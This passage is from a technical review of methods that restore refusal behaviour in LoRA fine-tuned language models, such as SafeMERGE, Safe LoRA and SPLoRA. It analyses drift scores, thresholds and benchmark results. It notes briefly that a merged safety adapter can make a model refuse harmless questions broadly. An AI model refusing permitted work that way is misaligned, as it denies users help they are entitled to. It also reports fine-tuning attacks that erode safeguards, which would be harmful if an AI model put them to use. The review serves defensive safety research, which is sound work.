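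Hsu and colleagues instead take a low score as a sign that the update deviates further from the alignment matrix. This reading is reasonable over part of the range. In the example, once at least 1% of the update's energy lies along the strong direction, increasing the component along that direction raises the score. If real updates all had a sizeable component along V's strongest directions, ranking modules by ρ would be close to ranking them by how well they match those directions.

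In a large module, though, an ordinary update might well fall outside that range. Suppose V has 4096 output directions, one of them ten times as strong as each of the others. A random update puts 1/4096 of its energy along the strong direction and scores 0.55. An update with 1% of its energy there matches V's main direction about 41 times as well but scores 0.20. The score returns to 0.55 only when the share reaches about 29%. At Safe LoRA's threshold of 0.35, the rule would flag the better-matched update and pass the random one.

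The example also shows that a random update has a baseline score, which depends only on the singular values of V and so differs from module to module. If V were a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the average of σ⁴ would be twice the square of the average of σ², by random-matrix theory. A random update would then score about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is almost exactly the threshold of 0.7 that Djuhera and colleagues recommend. For a random V with the shape of the value matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, the score would be 0.89. If a single direction held 10% of the energy of a 4096-row V, a random update could score at most 0.16.

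Real alignment differences are not random matrices, and neither paper reports their singular values, so the true baselines are unknown. These baselines could still account for much of the variation in scores. A module whose V has a few dominant directions will tend to score low under any update that isn't concentrated on them, so the rule could flag it regardless of the fine-tuning data. Scoring a batch of random rank-8 updates for every module would measure the baselines and take only a few matrix multiplications per module.

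### Thresholds and the number of flagged modules

Both methods adapt only the query and value matrices, at rank 8, so only those can be flagged. There are 64 of them in Llama-2-7B and the 8B Llama-3 models, and 56 in the 7B Qwen models. The table shows the preferred settings for each method.

| Method and model | Threshold τ | Flagged modules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.35 | 7 of 64 (11%) |
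| Safe LoRA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | not reported | about 35% |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.70 | 28 of 64 (44%) |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 29 of 64 (45%) |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.65 | 34 of 56 (61%) |

The Safe LoRA figures come from a dialogue-summary task with 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. Hsu and colleagues attribute the larger share on Llama-3 to its weaker alignment. On Llama-2, they project the seven modules that have notably low scores in a plot. The SafeMERGE figures come from fine-tuning on harmless data, mainly school mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues give the same count of 34 for Qwen-2.5.

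At these settings, SafeMERGE flags four times as many modules in Llama-2 as Safe LoRA does, even though only Safe LoRA's test included harmful fine-tuning data. Much of the difference must come from the threshold, since doubling τ can only increase the number of flagged modules. That number therefore doesn't measure how far a model has drifted.

Qwen has 28 query and 28 value matrices, so its 34 flagged modules must include at least six of each kind. Its value matrices are much wider than they are tall (512 by 3584), and random matrices of that shape would give a baseline of about 0.94. The flagged value modules score below 0.65, well under that baseline. Some of them must therefore have either a V with strongly unequal directions or an update that mixes strong and weak directions, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

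Results from Hsu and colleagues might show that ρ responds to harm. They projected 7 modules when 10% of the dialogue task's data was harmful, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. If they kept τ at 0.35 throughout, the scores fell as the share of harmful data rose, as the method assumes. But they don't say whether they did, and they may have chosen to project more modules because the damage was greater. They also projected seven modules in a model trained only on the harmless part of the data, but didn't report how many of its modules scored below 0.35, which would have been a useful control.

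The best threshold also varies between studies. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that the released Safe LoRA code uses 0.5 by default, and that 0.35 projected very few modules in their experiments and made almost no difference. They adapted all four attention matrices at rank 16, on smaller and newer models. The default of 0.5 cut successful attacks from 48.85% to 4.04% on Gemma-3-4B but left them at about 60% on Llama-3.2-3B. A single value of τ doesn't seem to carry over between models, as one would expect if each V has its own baseline.

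Djuhera and colleagues find more stable thresholds. The best values fall between 0.65 and 0.75 across models and hold across tasks. They chose these values on the same test questions they use to report results, then checked them on Llama-3.1 by tuning on 20% of the data and testing on the remaining 80%. This search gave about 0.7, slightly below the 0.75 they had picked for that model on the full set. They conclude that the threshold is structural and reflects drift in the modules rather than quirks of the data. But the stability could equally come from V, which is the same for every task on a given model. If V's singular values largely determine the scores, similar thresholds will work for every task.

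Only query and value matrices are scored, so 160 of the 224 modules in Llama-2-7B never receive a score. LoRA leaves those modules unchanged from the aligned model, so they contain no damage to repair. Some of them, in particular the feed-forward matrices, may still be essential to refusals. A module is flagged when its own update scores low, whether or not the model's refusals depend on that module.

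### Cosine similarity against Euclidean distance

Djuhera and colleagues prefer the cosine because they argue that a distance measure doesn't separate how much a module has changed from whether it has changed in an unsafe direction, and so flags useful updates. To support this, they ran SafeMERGE on two models fine-tuned on GSM8K, once with the cosine and once with Euclidean distance as the criterion. The table also includes each model's accuracy before fine-tuning, from their main results.

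| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no repair | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K accuracy | 73.80% | 78.24% | 42.10% | 78.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DirectHarm harmfulness | 11.30% | 28.30% | 17.40% | 8.80% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K accuracy | 58.38% | 70.13% | 45.30% | 72.90% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | DirectHarm harmfulness | 18.20% | 25.30% | 15.80% | 8.20% |

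Cosine similarity does better than Euclidean distance on every measure, but the gap is suspiciously large. With Euclidean distance, Llama-3.1 scored 42.10%, more than 30 points below the 73.80% scored by the model that had never trained on the task. A poor choice of modules could undo what the model learned in fine-tuning and bring the score back towards 73.80%, but it is hard to see how it could push the score so far below that.

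At worst, a selection rule in this method merges the wrong modules, possibly all of them. Merging everything does little damage elsewhere in the same paper. When Djuhera and colleagues merged the whole fine-tuned model with its aligned parent, accuracy was 77.10% for Llama-3.1 and 69.30% for Qwen-2. Those merges used the instruct model instead of the safety adapter, so the comparison is imperfect, but a small amount of a refusal-trained adapter should not lower arithmetic accuracy by 30 points.

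The number of flagged modules doesn't explain the harmfulness and accuracy results either. Djuhera and colleagues report that merging more modules makes a model safer and less accurate. If the distance criterion had flagged many modules, harmfulness should have been low, but it was 17.40%, about twice the rate with cosine similarity. If it had flagged few, accuracy should have stayed close to 78%. A different merging weight or an error in the merge would explain the results better than the choice of modules. Djuhera and colleagues don't report how they defined the distance, which threshold they used, or how many modules it flagged.

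Hsu and colleagues use a distance-based score as well, for a different purpose. To judge whether a whole model has trained in an unsafe direction, they calculate 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) for each module and combine the results. On Llama-2 the score was 0.80 after training on Alpaca, 0.73 after the dialogue task with its 100 harmful examples, and 0.45 after purely harmful training. They cite the low value as the reason for projecting every module in the purely harmful case. (The printed formula adds up the modules, but a total below 1 over 64 modules would need distances of around 80 or more, so the reported values are probably averages. In that case the typical distance runs from about 0.25 for Alpaca to 1.2 for the harmful data.)

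The ordering matches the harmfulness of the data, but the score also depends on the norm of V and the size of the update. C scales each of a set of perpendicular directions, and for a square module the average scaling factor equals the root-mean-square entry of V. If post-training changed a typical weight by 0.001, that factor is 0.001. For an update that isn't concentrated on V's strongest directions, CΔW would then be close to zero and the distance close to ‖ΔW‖, so the score would mostly reflect the size of the update. Djuhera and colleagues' objection to distances applies here, and the low score after harmful training may only reflect larger updates.

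## Merging only the flagged modules: SafeMERGE and its results

Once the drift score has flagged a module, SafeMERGE repairs it by blending its task update with an update trained on refusals.

### Two adapters and a blend

The method begins with two separate LoRA runs on the same aligned model. The task adapter learns from task data such as the GSM8K training problems, and the safety adapter learns from harmful requests paired with safe answers. Because both runs are ordinary LoRA, a developer can use standard fine-tuning software. Djuhera and colleagues wanted to avoid the custom training code that many earlier defences need.

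The safety examples come from a public collection by Bianchi and colleagues. For each model, Djuhera and colleagues trained four safety adapters, on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, with ten passes through the data for each, and kept the safest. The table gives each adapter's harmfulness rate on DirectHarm before merging.

| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
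|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% | 15.5% | 11.1% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 2,500 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 8.7% |

More data helped only up to a point, as both Qwen models were safer on both HexPhi and DirectHarm after 500 examples than after 2,500. Every version was safer on DirectHarm than the aligned model it started from, which makes the merged models' scores harder to interpret.

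The developer then computes the drift score ρ for every module of the task adapter. In a module that scores below τ, the task update gives way to a blend:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose one entry is 0.10 in the task update and −0.05 in the safety update. If the module scores below τ and α = 0.8, the merged entry is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.07. If the module scores at or above τ, the entry stays at 0.10. SafeMERGE does not train the model further after merging.

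The blend shrinks the task update to 80% of its size and adds a fifth of the safety update. Averaging with the aligned model would only shrink the task update. In the example, shrinking accounts for the drop from 0.10 to 0.08, and adding the safety update accounts for the drop from 0.08 to 0.07.

Each update's influence on the merged model depends on its size as well as the weight α gives it. If the safety update were four times as large as the task update, α = 0.8 would give them equal influence. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one fine-tuned to classify how harmful a request is and one to refuse adversarial requests. The merged model could lose the ability to classify requests and would instead refuse them broadly. The two updates were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.011), so opposing directions did not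 explain the loss. The refusal update was consistently larger across layers, and the merging methods that are sensitive to size favoured it.

A safety adapter could make a SafeMERGE model refuse too much in the same way. A model with high accuracy on GSM8K is not refusing school mathematics, but it could still refuse harmless questions about medicines or chemicals. The harmfulness rate would not reveal these refusals.

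The merge takes little compute. Djuhera and colleagues describe the compute as linear in the number of LoRA weights. This is true of the blend, but the score also involves multiplying by V, which in Llama-2 is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. Even so, scoring one module at rank 8 takes only about 270 million multiplications if the software multiplies in the most efficient order, a negligible load for a graphics processor. Training the safety adapter takes most of the compute, but a developer can train it once per model and reuse it for every later task.

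### Results on four models

The first version of the paper tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. A later version added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and three telecommunications tasks. The table shows results for the two main tasks. Each harmfulness cell gives the rates for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model after SafeMERGE, in that order.

| Model and task | DirectHarm (%) | HexPhi (%) | Task accuracy, aligned → SafeMERGE (%) |
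|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 | 2.0 → 16.4 → 5.7 | 22.67 → 26.96 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 → 28.3 → 8.8 | 7.9 → 14.7 → 6.3 | 73.80 → 78.50 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 18.2 → 25.3 → 8.2 | 11.5 → 16.8 → 7.5 | 58.38 → 72.90 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 → 22.1 → 10.1 | 13.2 → 17.3 → 10.3 | 54.60 → 78.40 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 → 12.5 → 8.1 | 2.0 → 6.2 → 4.3 | 55.20 → 72.20 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 → 23.5 → 9.1 | 7.9 → 12.2 → 6.8 | 74.40 → 79.00 |
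| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 18.2 → 26.0 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 13.2 → 5.9 | 73.60 → 80.30 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 → 20.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 17.8 → 8.7 | 73.20 → 79.50 |

SafeMERGE lowered the harmfulness rate in all eight cases, with little loss of accuracy. Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 27.37% after fine-tuning to 26.96% after the merge, a loss of about five of the test's 1,319 questions, and its score on PubMedQA fell from 72.60% to 72.20%. Llama-3.1's score on GSM8K rose from 78.24% to 78.50%.

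Qwen-2's accuracy rose by more, from 70.13% to 72.90% on GSM8K and from 79.60% to 80.30% on PubMedQA. The model may have overfitted during its six passes through GSM8K, and shrinking an update can improve an overfitted model.

GSM8K is a weak test of whether a repair preserves Llama-2's task learning, because fine-tuning raised the score by only 4.7 points. PubMedQA is a better test because fine-tuning raised the score by 17.4 points. SafeMERGE kept 17.0 of those points.

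The telecom tasks are closer to a real deployment. TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM contain questions about telecom standards, implementations and engineering practice, many with lists, tables or formulas. Djuhera and colleagues held back 20% of each dataset for testing and had another language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compare the models' answers with the reference answers. They reused each model's threshold from the earlier experiments and set α to 0.7 throughout.

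Fine-tuning on TeleData did the most damage to safety, raising Llama-2's DirectHarm rate from 5.0% to 36.7%. SafeMERGE brought the rate down to 6.9%, while accuracy fell from 38.7% to 38.5%. Across all twelve combinations of model and telecom task, the merged model lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy relative to the fine-tuned one and had the lowest harmfulness rate of the repair methods compared, on both safety tests. Because SafeMERGE's settings were fixed, these results are the paper's most convincing evidence that the method transfers to new tasks without retuning.

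### Where other repairs did better

Djuhera and colleagues write that SafeMERGE has the highest task performance and the lowest harmfulness across all models and tasks, but their tables contain exceptions. The two cases below show the main ones. SafeInstruct, also from Bianchi and colleagues, mixes safety examples into the task data before fine-tuning, so it prevents damage instead of repairing it. "Whole-model average" is Djuhera and colleagues' version of the merge with the aligned model that Farn and colleagues proposed.

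| Model | Llama-2, PubMedQA: accuracy | DirectHarm | HexPhi | Qwen-2, GSM8K: accuracy | DirectHarm | HexPhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 55.20% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 58.38% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 72.60% | 12.5% | 6.2% | 70.13% | 25.3% | 16.8% |
| SafeInstruct | 71.20% | 12.2% | 6.3% | 72.69% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| RESTA | 57.10% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 60.73% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| Whole-model average | 64.50% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 69.30% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
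| Safe LoRA | 71.40% | 10.7% | 5.9% | 74.37% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.20% | 8.1% | 4.3% | 72.90% | 8.2% | 7.5% |

On Llama-2, RESTA is at least as safe as SafeMERGE. With PubMedQA, it has a lower DirectHarm rate but far lower accuracy. With GSM8K, both methods have a DirectHarm rate of 7.5%, and RESTA has a lower HexPhi rate, at 4.3% against 5.7%. RESTA scores 24.94% on GSM8K, two points lower than SafeMERGE.

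On Qwen-2, Safe LoRA has better task scores than SafeMERGE. It reaches 74.37% on GSM8K, and 82.80% on PubMedQA compared with SafeMERGE's 80.30%. But it barely improves safety, lowering the DirectHarm rate after GSM8K training only from 25.3% to 22.3%. A developer who cares about both task performance and safety would still pick SafeMERGE here.

SafeInstruct takes its safety examples from the same collection as the safety adapter, which makes it the fairest comparison in that respect. On Llama-2 with GSM8K, it ties with SafeMERGE on DirectHarm and loses one point of accuracy. With PubMedQA it has almost no effect, probably because its 2,500 safety examples make up at most 1.2% of the training data, compared with 28% for GSM8K. The safety adapter is trained only on safety data, so a large task dataset doesn't dilute it.

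This advantage also makes some comparisons uneven. For TSpecLLM, Djuhera and colleagues gave SafeInstruct 10 safety examples but trained the safety adapter on 1,000. SafeInstruct still cut Llama-2's DirectHarm rate from 12.9% to 7.5%, while SafeMERGE cut it to 6.3%.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. The 1.4-point gap between RESTA and SafeMERGE on HexPhi, for Llama-2 with GSM8K, amounts to about five answers, which random sampling could easily produce. ShieldGemma, the second judge, gave rates within 1.3 points of the first judge's, but this agreement doesn't show how much the answers would vary between sampling runs.

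Training runs may vary even more. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into Llama-2's PubMedQA data, the DirectHarm rate was 26.0%, compared with 12.5% without them. This gap of more than ten points more likely reflects variation between runs on nearly identical data than harm caused by the safety examples. Repairs applied to the same fine-tuned model share any random variation from its training, so comparisons among them are more reliable than comparisons with SafeInstruct, which needs its own training run. SafeMERGE also leads the other repairs consistently, with the lowest DirectHarm rate, or a tie for the lowest, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

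### What the selection contributes

Unlike a whole-model average, SafeMERGE merges only the flagged modules, and it merges them with a safety adapter instead of the plain aligned weights. Its better results could come from either change.

The safety adapter clearly adds some safety of its own. After fine-tuning on any of the five tasks, the repaired Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 were safer than the original aligned models on DirectHarm and HexPhi. For example, Llama-3.1 trained on GSM8K ended at 8.8% on DirectHarm, compared with 11.3% for the aligned model. Undoing the damage from fine-tuning would only return a model to about where it started, so the extra safety must come from the adapter, which taught the model refusals that its developer's training had not. This also explains Llama-2, whose aligned version was already the safest of the four. The adapter had little to add, and the repaired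 Llama-2 remained less safe than the original on every task.

In the telecom experiments, Djuhera and colleagues gave Safe LoRA the same thresholds as SafeMERGE. The two methods use the same score, so they must have flagged the same modules. After training on TeleData, Qwen-2's DirectHarm rate was 34.5%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 21.8% and SafeMERGE to 12.1%. The 9.7-point gap therefore comes from the difference between multiplying the flagged weights by C and blending in weights trained on refusals.

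Safe LoRA's results on TeleData also give some support to the selection, because they involve no safety adapter. The table shows how much harm each repair undid and how much task learning it destroyed. Undoing 100% of the harm would mean returning to the aligned model's DirectHarm rate.

| Model, after TeleData training | Added harm undone by Safe LoRA | Task gain lost with Safe LoRA | Added harm undone by whole-model average | Task gain lost with whole-model average |
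|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 84% | 14% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 | 91% | 6% | 85% | 51% |
| Qwen-2 | 78% | 16% | 104% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 65% | 29% | 81% | 49% |

Changing only the flagged modules undid most of the harm from fine-tuning and kept most of the learning, while changing every module undid a similar amount of harm, or more, but lost about half the learning. One would expect this if the damage were concentrated in the flagged modules.

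One might also expect this if the modules were interchangeable. Harmfulness may be easier to reverse than task learning, whichever part of the update a developer removes. The uniform average of Farn and colleagues removed nearly all the harm on their medical task without lowering the task score, so merging a random subset of modules might do the same.

Djuhera and colleagues raised the merging threshold τ step by step on Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2 models fine-tuned on GSM8K. At τ = 0, no modules merge, so the fine-tuned model is unchanged. As τ rises, more modules merge, and the model becomes safer but less accurate. At τ = 1, the result converges to a full merge of the task and safety adapters. Merging as few as eight modules substantially reduced harmfulness in all three models.

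A sweep that merged modules in random order would start and end at the same points as one that merged them in order of drift score, because both go from no merging to a full merge. To show that the drift score picks good modules, the sweep in score order would need to give lower harmfulness than the random sweep at the same accuracy between those points. Djuhera and colleagues do not report a random sweep.

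Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with a few safety examples, which makes the result for eight modules less surprising. A fifth of a safety update in eight modules may be enough to do the same, and it isn't clear that those modules have to be the lowest-scoring ones.

Djuhera and colleagues also don't run the opposite test, merging the unflagged modules and leaving the flagged ones alone. If the score works, this should restore much less safety. Llama-2 has 36 unflagged modules and 28 flagged ones, which would slightly favor the unflagged set, but a developer could merge only 28 of the 36. Neither control needs any training, because both adapters already exist, but each would take a new merge and another run of the safety and accuracy tests.

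A weaker full merge would be a third useful control. With α at 0.8, SafeMERGE gives the safety adapter a weight of 0.2 in 28 of Llama-2's modules. The same total weight spread evenly over all 64 modules would be about 0.09 each, or α = 0.91. If this full merge did as well, selection would be unnecessary. The sweeps do not include it, because they vary τ at one α and α at one τ. Djuhera and colleagues say that τ and α shouldn't be analysed in isolation. They found that the best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, and that more weight on the safety adapter made the model safer but less accurate. They also tried two more elaborate merging rules. DARE matched the linear blend, and TIES gave inconsistent results.

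Comparing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance doesn't fill the gap either, because the choice of modules can't explain why accuracy is so low with Euclidean distance.

*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) runs a test of this kind by putting the original weights back in selected layers of a merged model and measuring how much the scores on three safety benchmarks change. Restoring layers mostly made the model less safe. The effect was spread over many layers, but some mattered much more than others. The same procedure applied to SafeMERGE would show whether the flagged modules account for the gain in safety, and whether a low drift score predicts a large contribution.

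### Tuning on the test prompts

Djuhera and colleagues chose the threshold, the size of the safety adapter and α on the same prompts they used for the final results. Picking the best of many settings on noisy measurements makes that setting look better than it is. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so those results should be biased too, although a method with more settings to choose from benefits more.

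They defend this by saying that neither benchmark has a separate validation set and that earlier work, including the methods they compare against, did the same. Their one check was the 20/80 split on Llama-3.1 with GSM8K, which gave a threshold of about 0.7 and held-out scores consistent with their main results.

The check makes it unlikely that the threshold for that model depends on a few particular prompts. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harmful request, because the 80% and the 20% come from the same benchmarks. It also covers only one of the twenty combinations of model and task. The telecom experiments support the settings more broadly, because Djuhera and colleagues reused each model's threshold on new tasks, but they again measured harm with DirectHarm and HexPhi.

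### Tests by other groups

Few outside groups have tested SafeMERGE. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own repair method, which also adds a reusable safety adapter to a fine-tuned model but uses a small amount of safety data to learn how strongly to apply it in each layer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on four text classification and question answering tasks, with 9,000 examples each. Every method that needed safety data received the same 3,000 examples, and each competing method ran with its default settings.

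The table shows the average share of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and DirectRefusal, along with average task accuracy. SaLoRA, another competing method, changes the fine-tuning process itself.

| Model | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 35.4% | – | 43.4% | – |
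| Fine-tuned | 47.5% | 90.8% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.6% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 87.9% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 90.8% | 42.0% | 87.2% |
| SaLoRA | 36.8% | 90.9% | 46.4% | 86.5% |
| SafeGene | 33.8% | 91.0% | 32.0% | 87.1% |

(The figure of 46.4% is the average of SaLoRA's four task results. Wang and colleagues print 41.18%, which doesn't match those results and would put SaLoRA ahead of SafeMERGE.)

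The comparison confirms the main pattern. SafeMERGE undid about 80% of the added harm on the larger model and all of it on the smaller one, with almost no loss of accuracy, and it beat Safe LoRA on both models. But the effect was smaller than in the original paper. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMERGE always brought harmfulness below the aligned model's rate in Djuhera and colleagues' tests, but left it slightly above that rate in Wang and colleagues' tests.

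Several factors could explain this. The default settings may not suit these tasks, and Wang and colleagues have an interest in their own method succeeding. They also used a safety-misaligned model as the reference for both Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, presumably in place of the base model, so V differed from the V in the original experiments.

The absolute rates are hard to trust because they depend on the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues mainly used Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model, which marked about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful over three benchmarks. When they gave a sample of 2,400 answers to a different judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, it marked 80 (3.3%) as harmful. With both judges, fine-tuning raised the harmful rate and SafeGene lowered it, but the second evaluation did not include SafeMERGE.

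Wang and colleagues did run a random control for their selection rule. SafeGene ranks layers by how much more strongly they respond to harmful text than to benign text, and keeps the top 70%. Keeping a random 70% gave more harmful answers at a similar accuracy. The result doesn't carry over to SafeMERGE, because SafeGene's rule uses the model's activations on real prompts and the drift score uses only weights. But it does show that the choice of layers to receive the safety update can matter.

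Other recent comparisons leave out SafeMERGE, including the table of repairs in *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), which tests Safe LoRA and two related methods against a new repair.

All published results for SafeMERGE come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024. None of these models reasons at length before it answers. *When Skills Meet Safety*, a study of jailbreaks on merged models, lists SafeMERGE among several merging methods that researchers have evaluated only with static tests on narrow sets of models or skills.

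## Other repairs: projection, pruning and replacement of smaller parts

SafeMERGE scores each module separately and blends the flagged ones with a safety adapter. Some other repairs select parts much smaller than a module, and some project, delete, weaken or replace the selected part instead of blending it. Most papers change both the size of the part and the way it is repaired, so it is hard to tell which change produced a better result.

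Safe LoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA select whole modules, as SafeMERGE does, while CSULoRA splits each module's update into four blocks. Three further methods select smaller parts. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOMF, which selects individual weights. Seven months later, *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) selected individual entries of LoRA's two thin matrices. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects directions in a module's output.

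| Method | Part it selects | Basis for the selection | What it does to the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | Module | Low drift score | Blends it with a safety adapter |
| Safe LoRA | Module | Low drift score | Multiplies the update by C |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Module | Large distance between the update and its projection | Deletes the update |
| CSULoRA | Three of four blocks of every update | Position relative to V's main directions | Shrinks them |
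| LSSF | Output directions of every module | Activations on harmful requests | Adds a safety vector along them |
| SOMF | Single weight | Mask trained on safe and unsafe answers | Returns it to its aligned value |
| NLSR | Single entry of a LoRA matrix | Contribution to refusals, in modules that have drifted | Replaces it from a safer model |

None of the papers on the other six methods tests SafeMERGE, but some of them test one another.

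### Projecting modules

The main test of Safe LoRA simulates a customer whose training data contains some harmful material. Hsu and colleagues used the dialogue-summary task, with 1,000 ordinary and 100 harmful examples, and projected seven of Llama-2's modules. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer to a harmful request contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The task score is Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

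| Model | Attack success, fine-tuned → Safe LoRA | Rouge-1, fine-tuned → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.45% → 8.79% | 50.66 → 49.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.61% → 10.30% | 49.37 → 49.04 |
| Gemma | 93.33% → 32.42% | 49.95 → 46.49 |

The repaired Llama-2 was about as safe as a copy trained only on the summaries, which had an attack success rate of 9.70%. It lost only about 5% of its Rouge-1 gain over the original chat model, which scored 34. Gemma lost about 20% of its gain and still complied with a third of the requests.

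The size of the improvement on Llama-2 is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues also varied the share of harmful data, and their 10% case nominally repeats the main experiment. In that case the unrepaired model had an attack success rate of only 18.18%, which the repair lowered to 12%. The two unrepaired models presumably differ because of randomness in training or a setting the paper doesn't mention. The repair lowered the rate much more when the share of harmful data was larger, from 66.67% to 8.79% at 30% and from 80.91% to 10.30% at 50%, though Hsu and colleagues also projected more modules in these cases.

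In the purely harmful test, the rate fell from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as the original chat model's. Hsu and colleagues projected every module in this test, so the result provides no evidence about the selection rule.

SafeInstruct, a much simpler defence, did almost as well as Safe LoRA on the dialogue task. With only ten safety examples mixed into the training data, it reduced Llama-2's attack success rate to 10.30% and scored slightly higher than Safe LoRA on Rouge-1. Safe LoRA's attack success rate was lower by five answers out of 330. On Llama-3, SafeInstruct was safer than Safe LoRA, at 8.48%. Safe LoRA has a clearer advantage with large datasets, which dilute the safety examples. After training on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, the attack success rate was 80% with SafeInstruct and 6.67% with Safe LoRA.

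The Alpaca result also shows a weakness in the attack success rate. The unrepaired model scored 86.67%, but GPT-4 rated its answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. Many of the answers counted as successful attacks must have lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful.

### Deleting modules

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, or SPLoRA, deletes the updates of the flagged modules, which restores the aligned weights there. It uses a distance where Safe LoRA uses a cosine. For each module, let P be the exact projector built from V, and let

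d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖,

the length of the part of the update that the projection removes. The score is then

u = (d_max − d_min)/IQR × (d − d_mean),

where IQR, the interquartile range, is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances. The method deletes the ten modules with the highest u.

As the formulas define it, this normalisation doesn't change which modules are selected, although the researchers present it as an improvement for high-dimensional weights. The mean, the range and the IQR are the same for every module in a model, so ranking modules by u gives the same order as ranking them by d. The rule therefore deletes the ten updates with the longest part outside the subspace. Doubling the size of an update doubles its distance, so large updates are more likely to be deleted, whatever their direction. Djuhera and colleagues chose the cosine for SafeMERGE to avoid this.

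*Safe Pruning LoRA* includes an intermediate method, SRLoRA, which selects modules by distance, as SPLoRA does, but projects them, as Safe LoRA does. Comparing it with the other two separates the effects of selection and repair. The table gives attack success rates after training on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Each method changed ten modules.

| Model | No repair | Safe LoRA (cosine, project) | SRLoRA (distance, project) | SPLoRA (distance, delete) |
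|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.32% | 8.57% | 6.73% | 6.92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.52% | 9.37% | 6.23% | 5.73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.52% | 9.40% | 9.07% | 8.85% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.46% | 33.56% | 29.65% | 25.64% |

Projection and deletion gave nearly the same safety on the three Llama models, so the part of a module that survives projection may be too small to matter. That would explain Safe LoRA's results without any special connection between V and safety.

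The two selection rules gave similar safety, differing by 0.3 to 3.9 points, even though they chose quite different modules. The ten modules selected by cosine were mostly in the first and last layers, while the ten selected by distance were spread throughout the network. The experiments did not include a random selection of modules, so they do not show whether either rule is better than chance.

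Results on Llama-2 with different numbers of deletions give a rough idea of the noise. The attack success rate was 7.93% with five deletions, 6.92% with ten, 7.56% with fifteen and 8.62% with twenty. Deleting every update would restore the original model, which scored 5.22%, so one would expect the rate to fall more or less steadily as deletions increase. Instead, it rose after ten deletions by about as much as SPLoRA's lead over Safe LoRA on the same model. The researchers chose ten because it scored best in this test.

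Other figures in the paper also warrant caution. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat has an attack success rate of 5.22% in one experiment and 15.45% in another, perhaps because the prompt format changed. One SPLoRA model has a harmfulness score of 0.79, even though the scale runs from 1 to 5.

### Weakening part of an update

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA to avoid deciding whether to keep or discard a whole module. It treats every adapted module the same way and needs no threshold.

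The method first chooses V's main directions by keeping the fewest that together hold at least 95% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. If V's singular values were 10, 3 and 1, their squares would be 100, 9 and 1. The strongest direction would hold 91% of the energy and the top two 99%, so the method would keep two.

This gives an orthogonal projector P_L for the module's outputs and another, P_R, for its inputs. Together they split the update into four blocks that add up to ΔW:

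- P_L ΔW P_R, inside both subspaces
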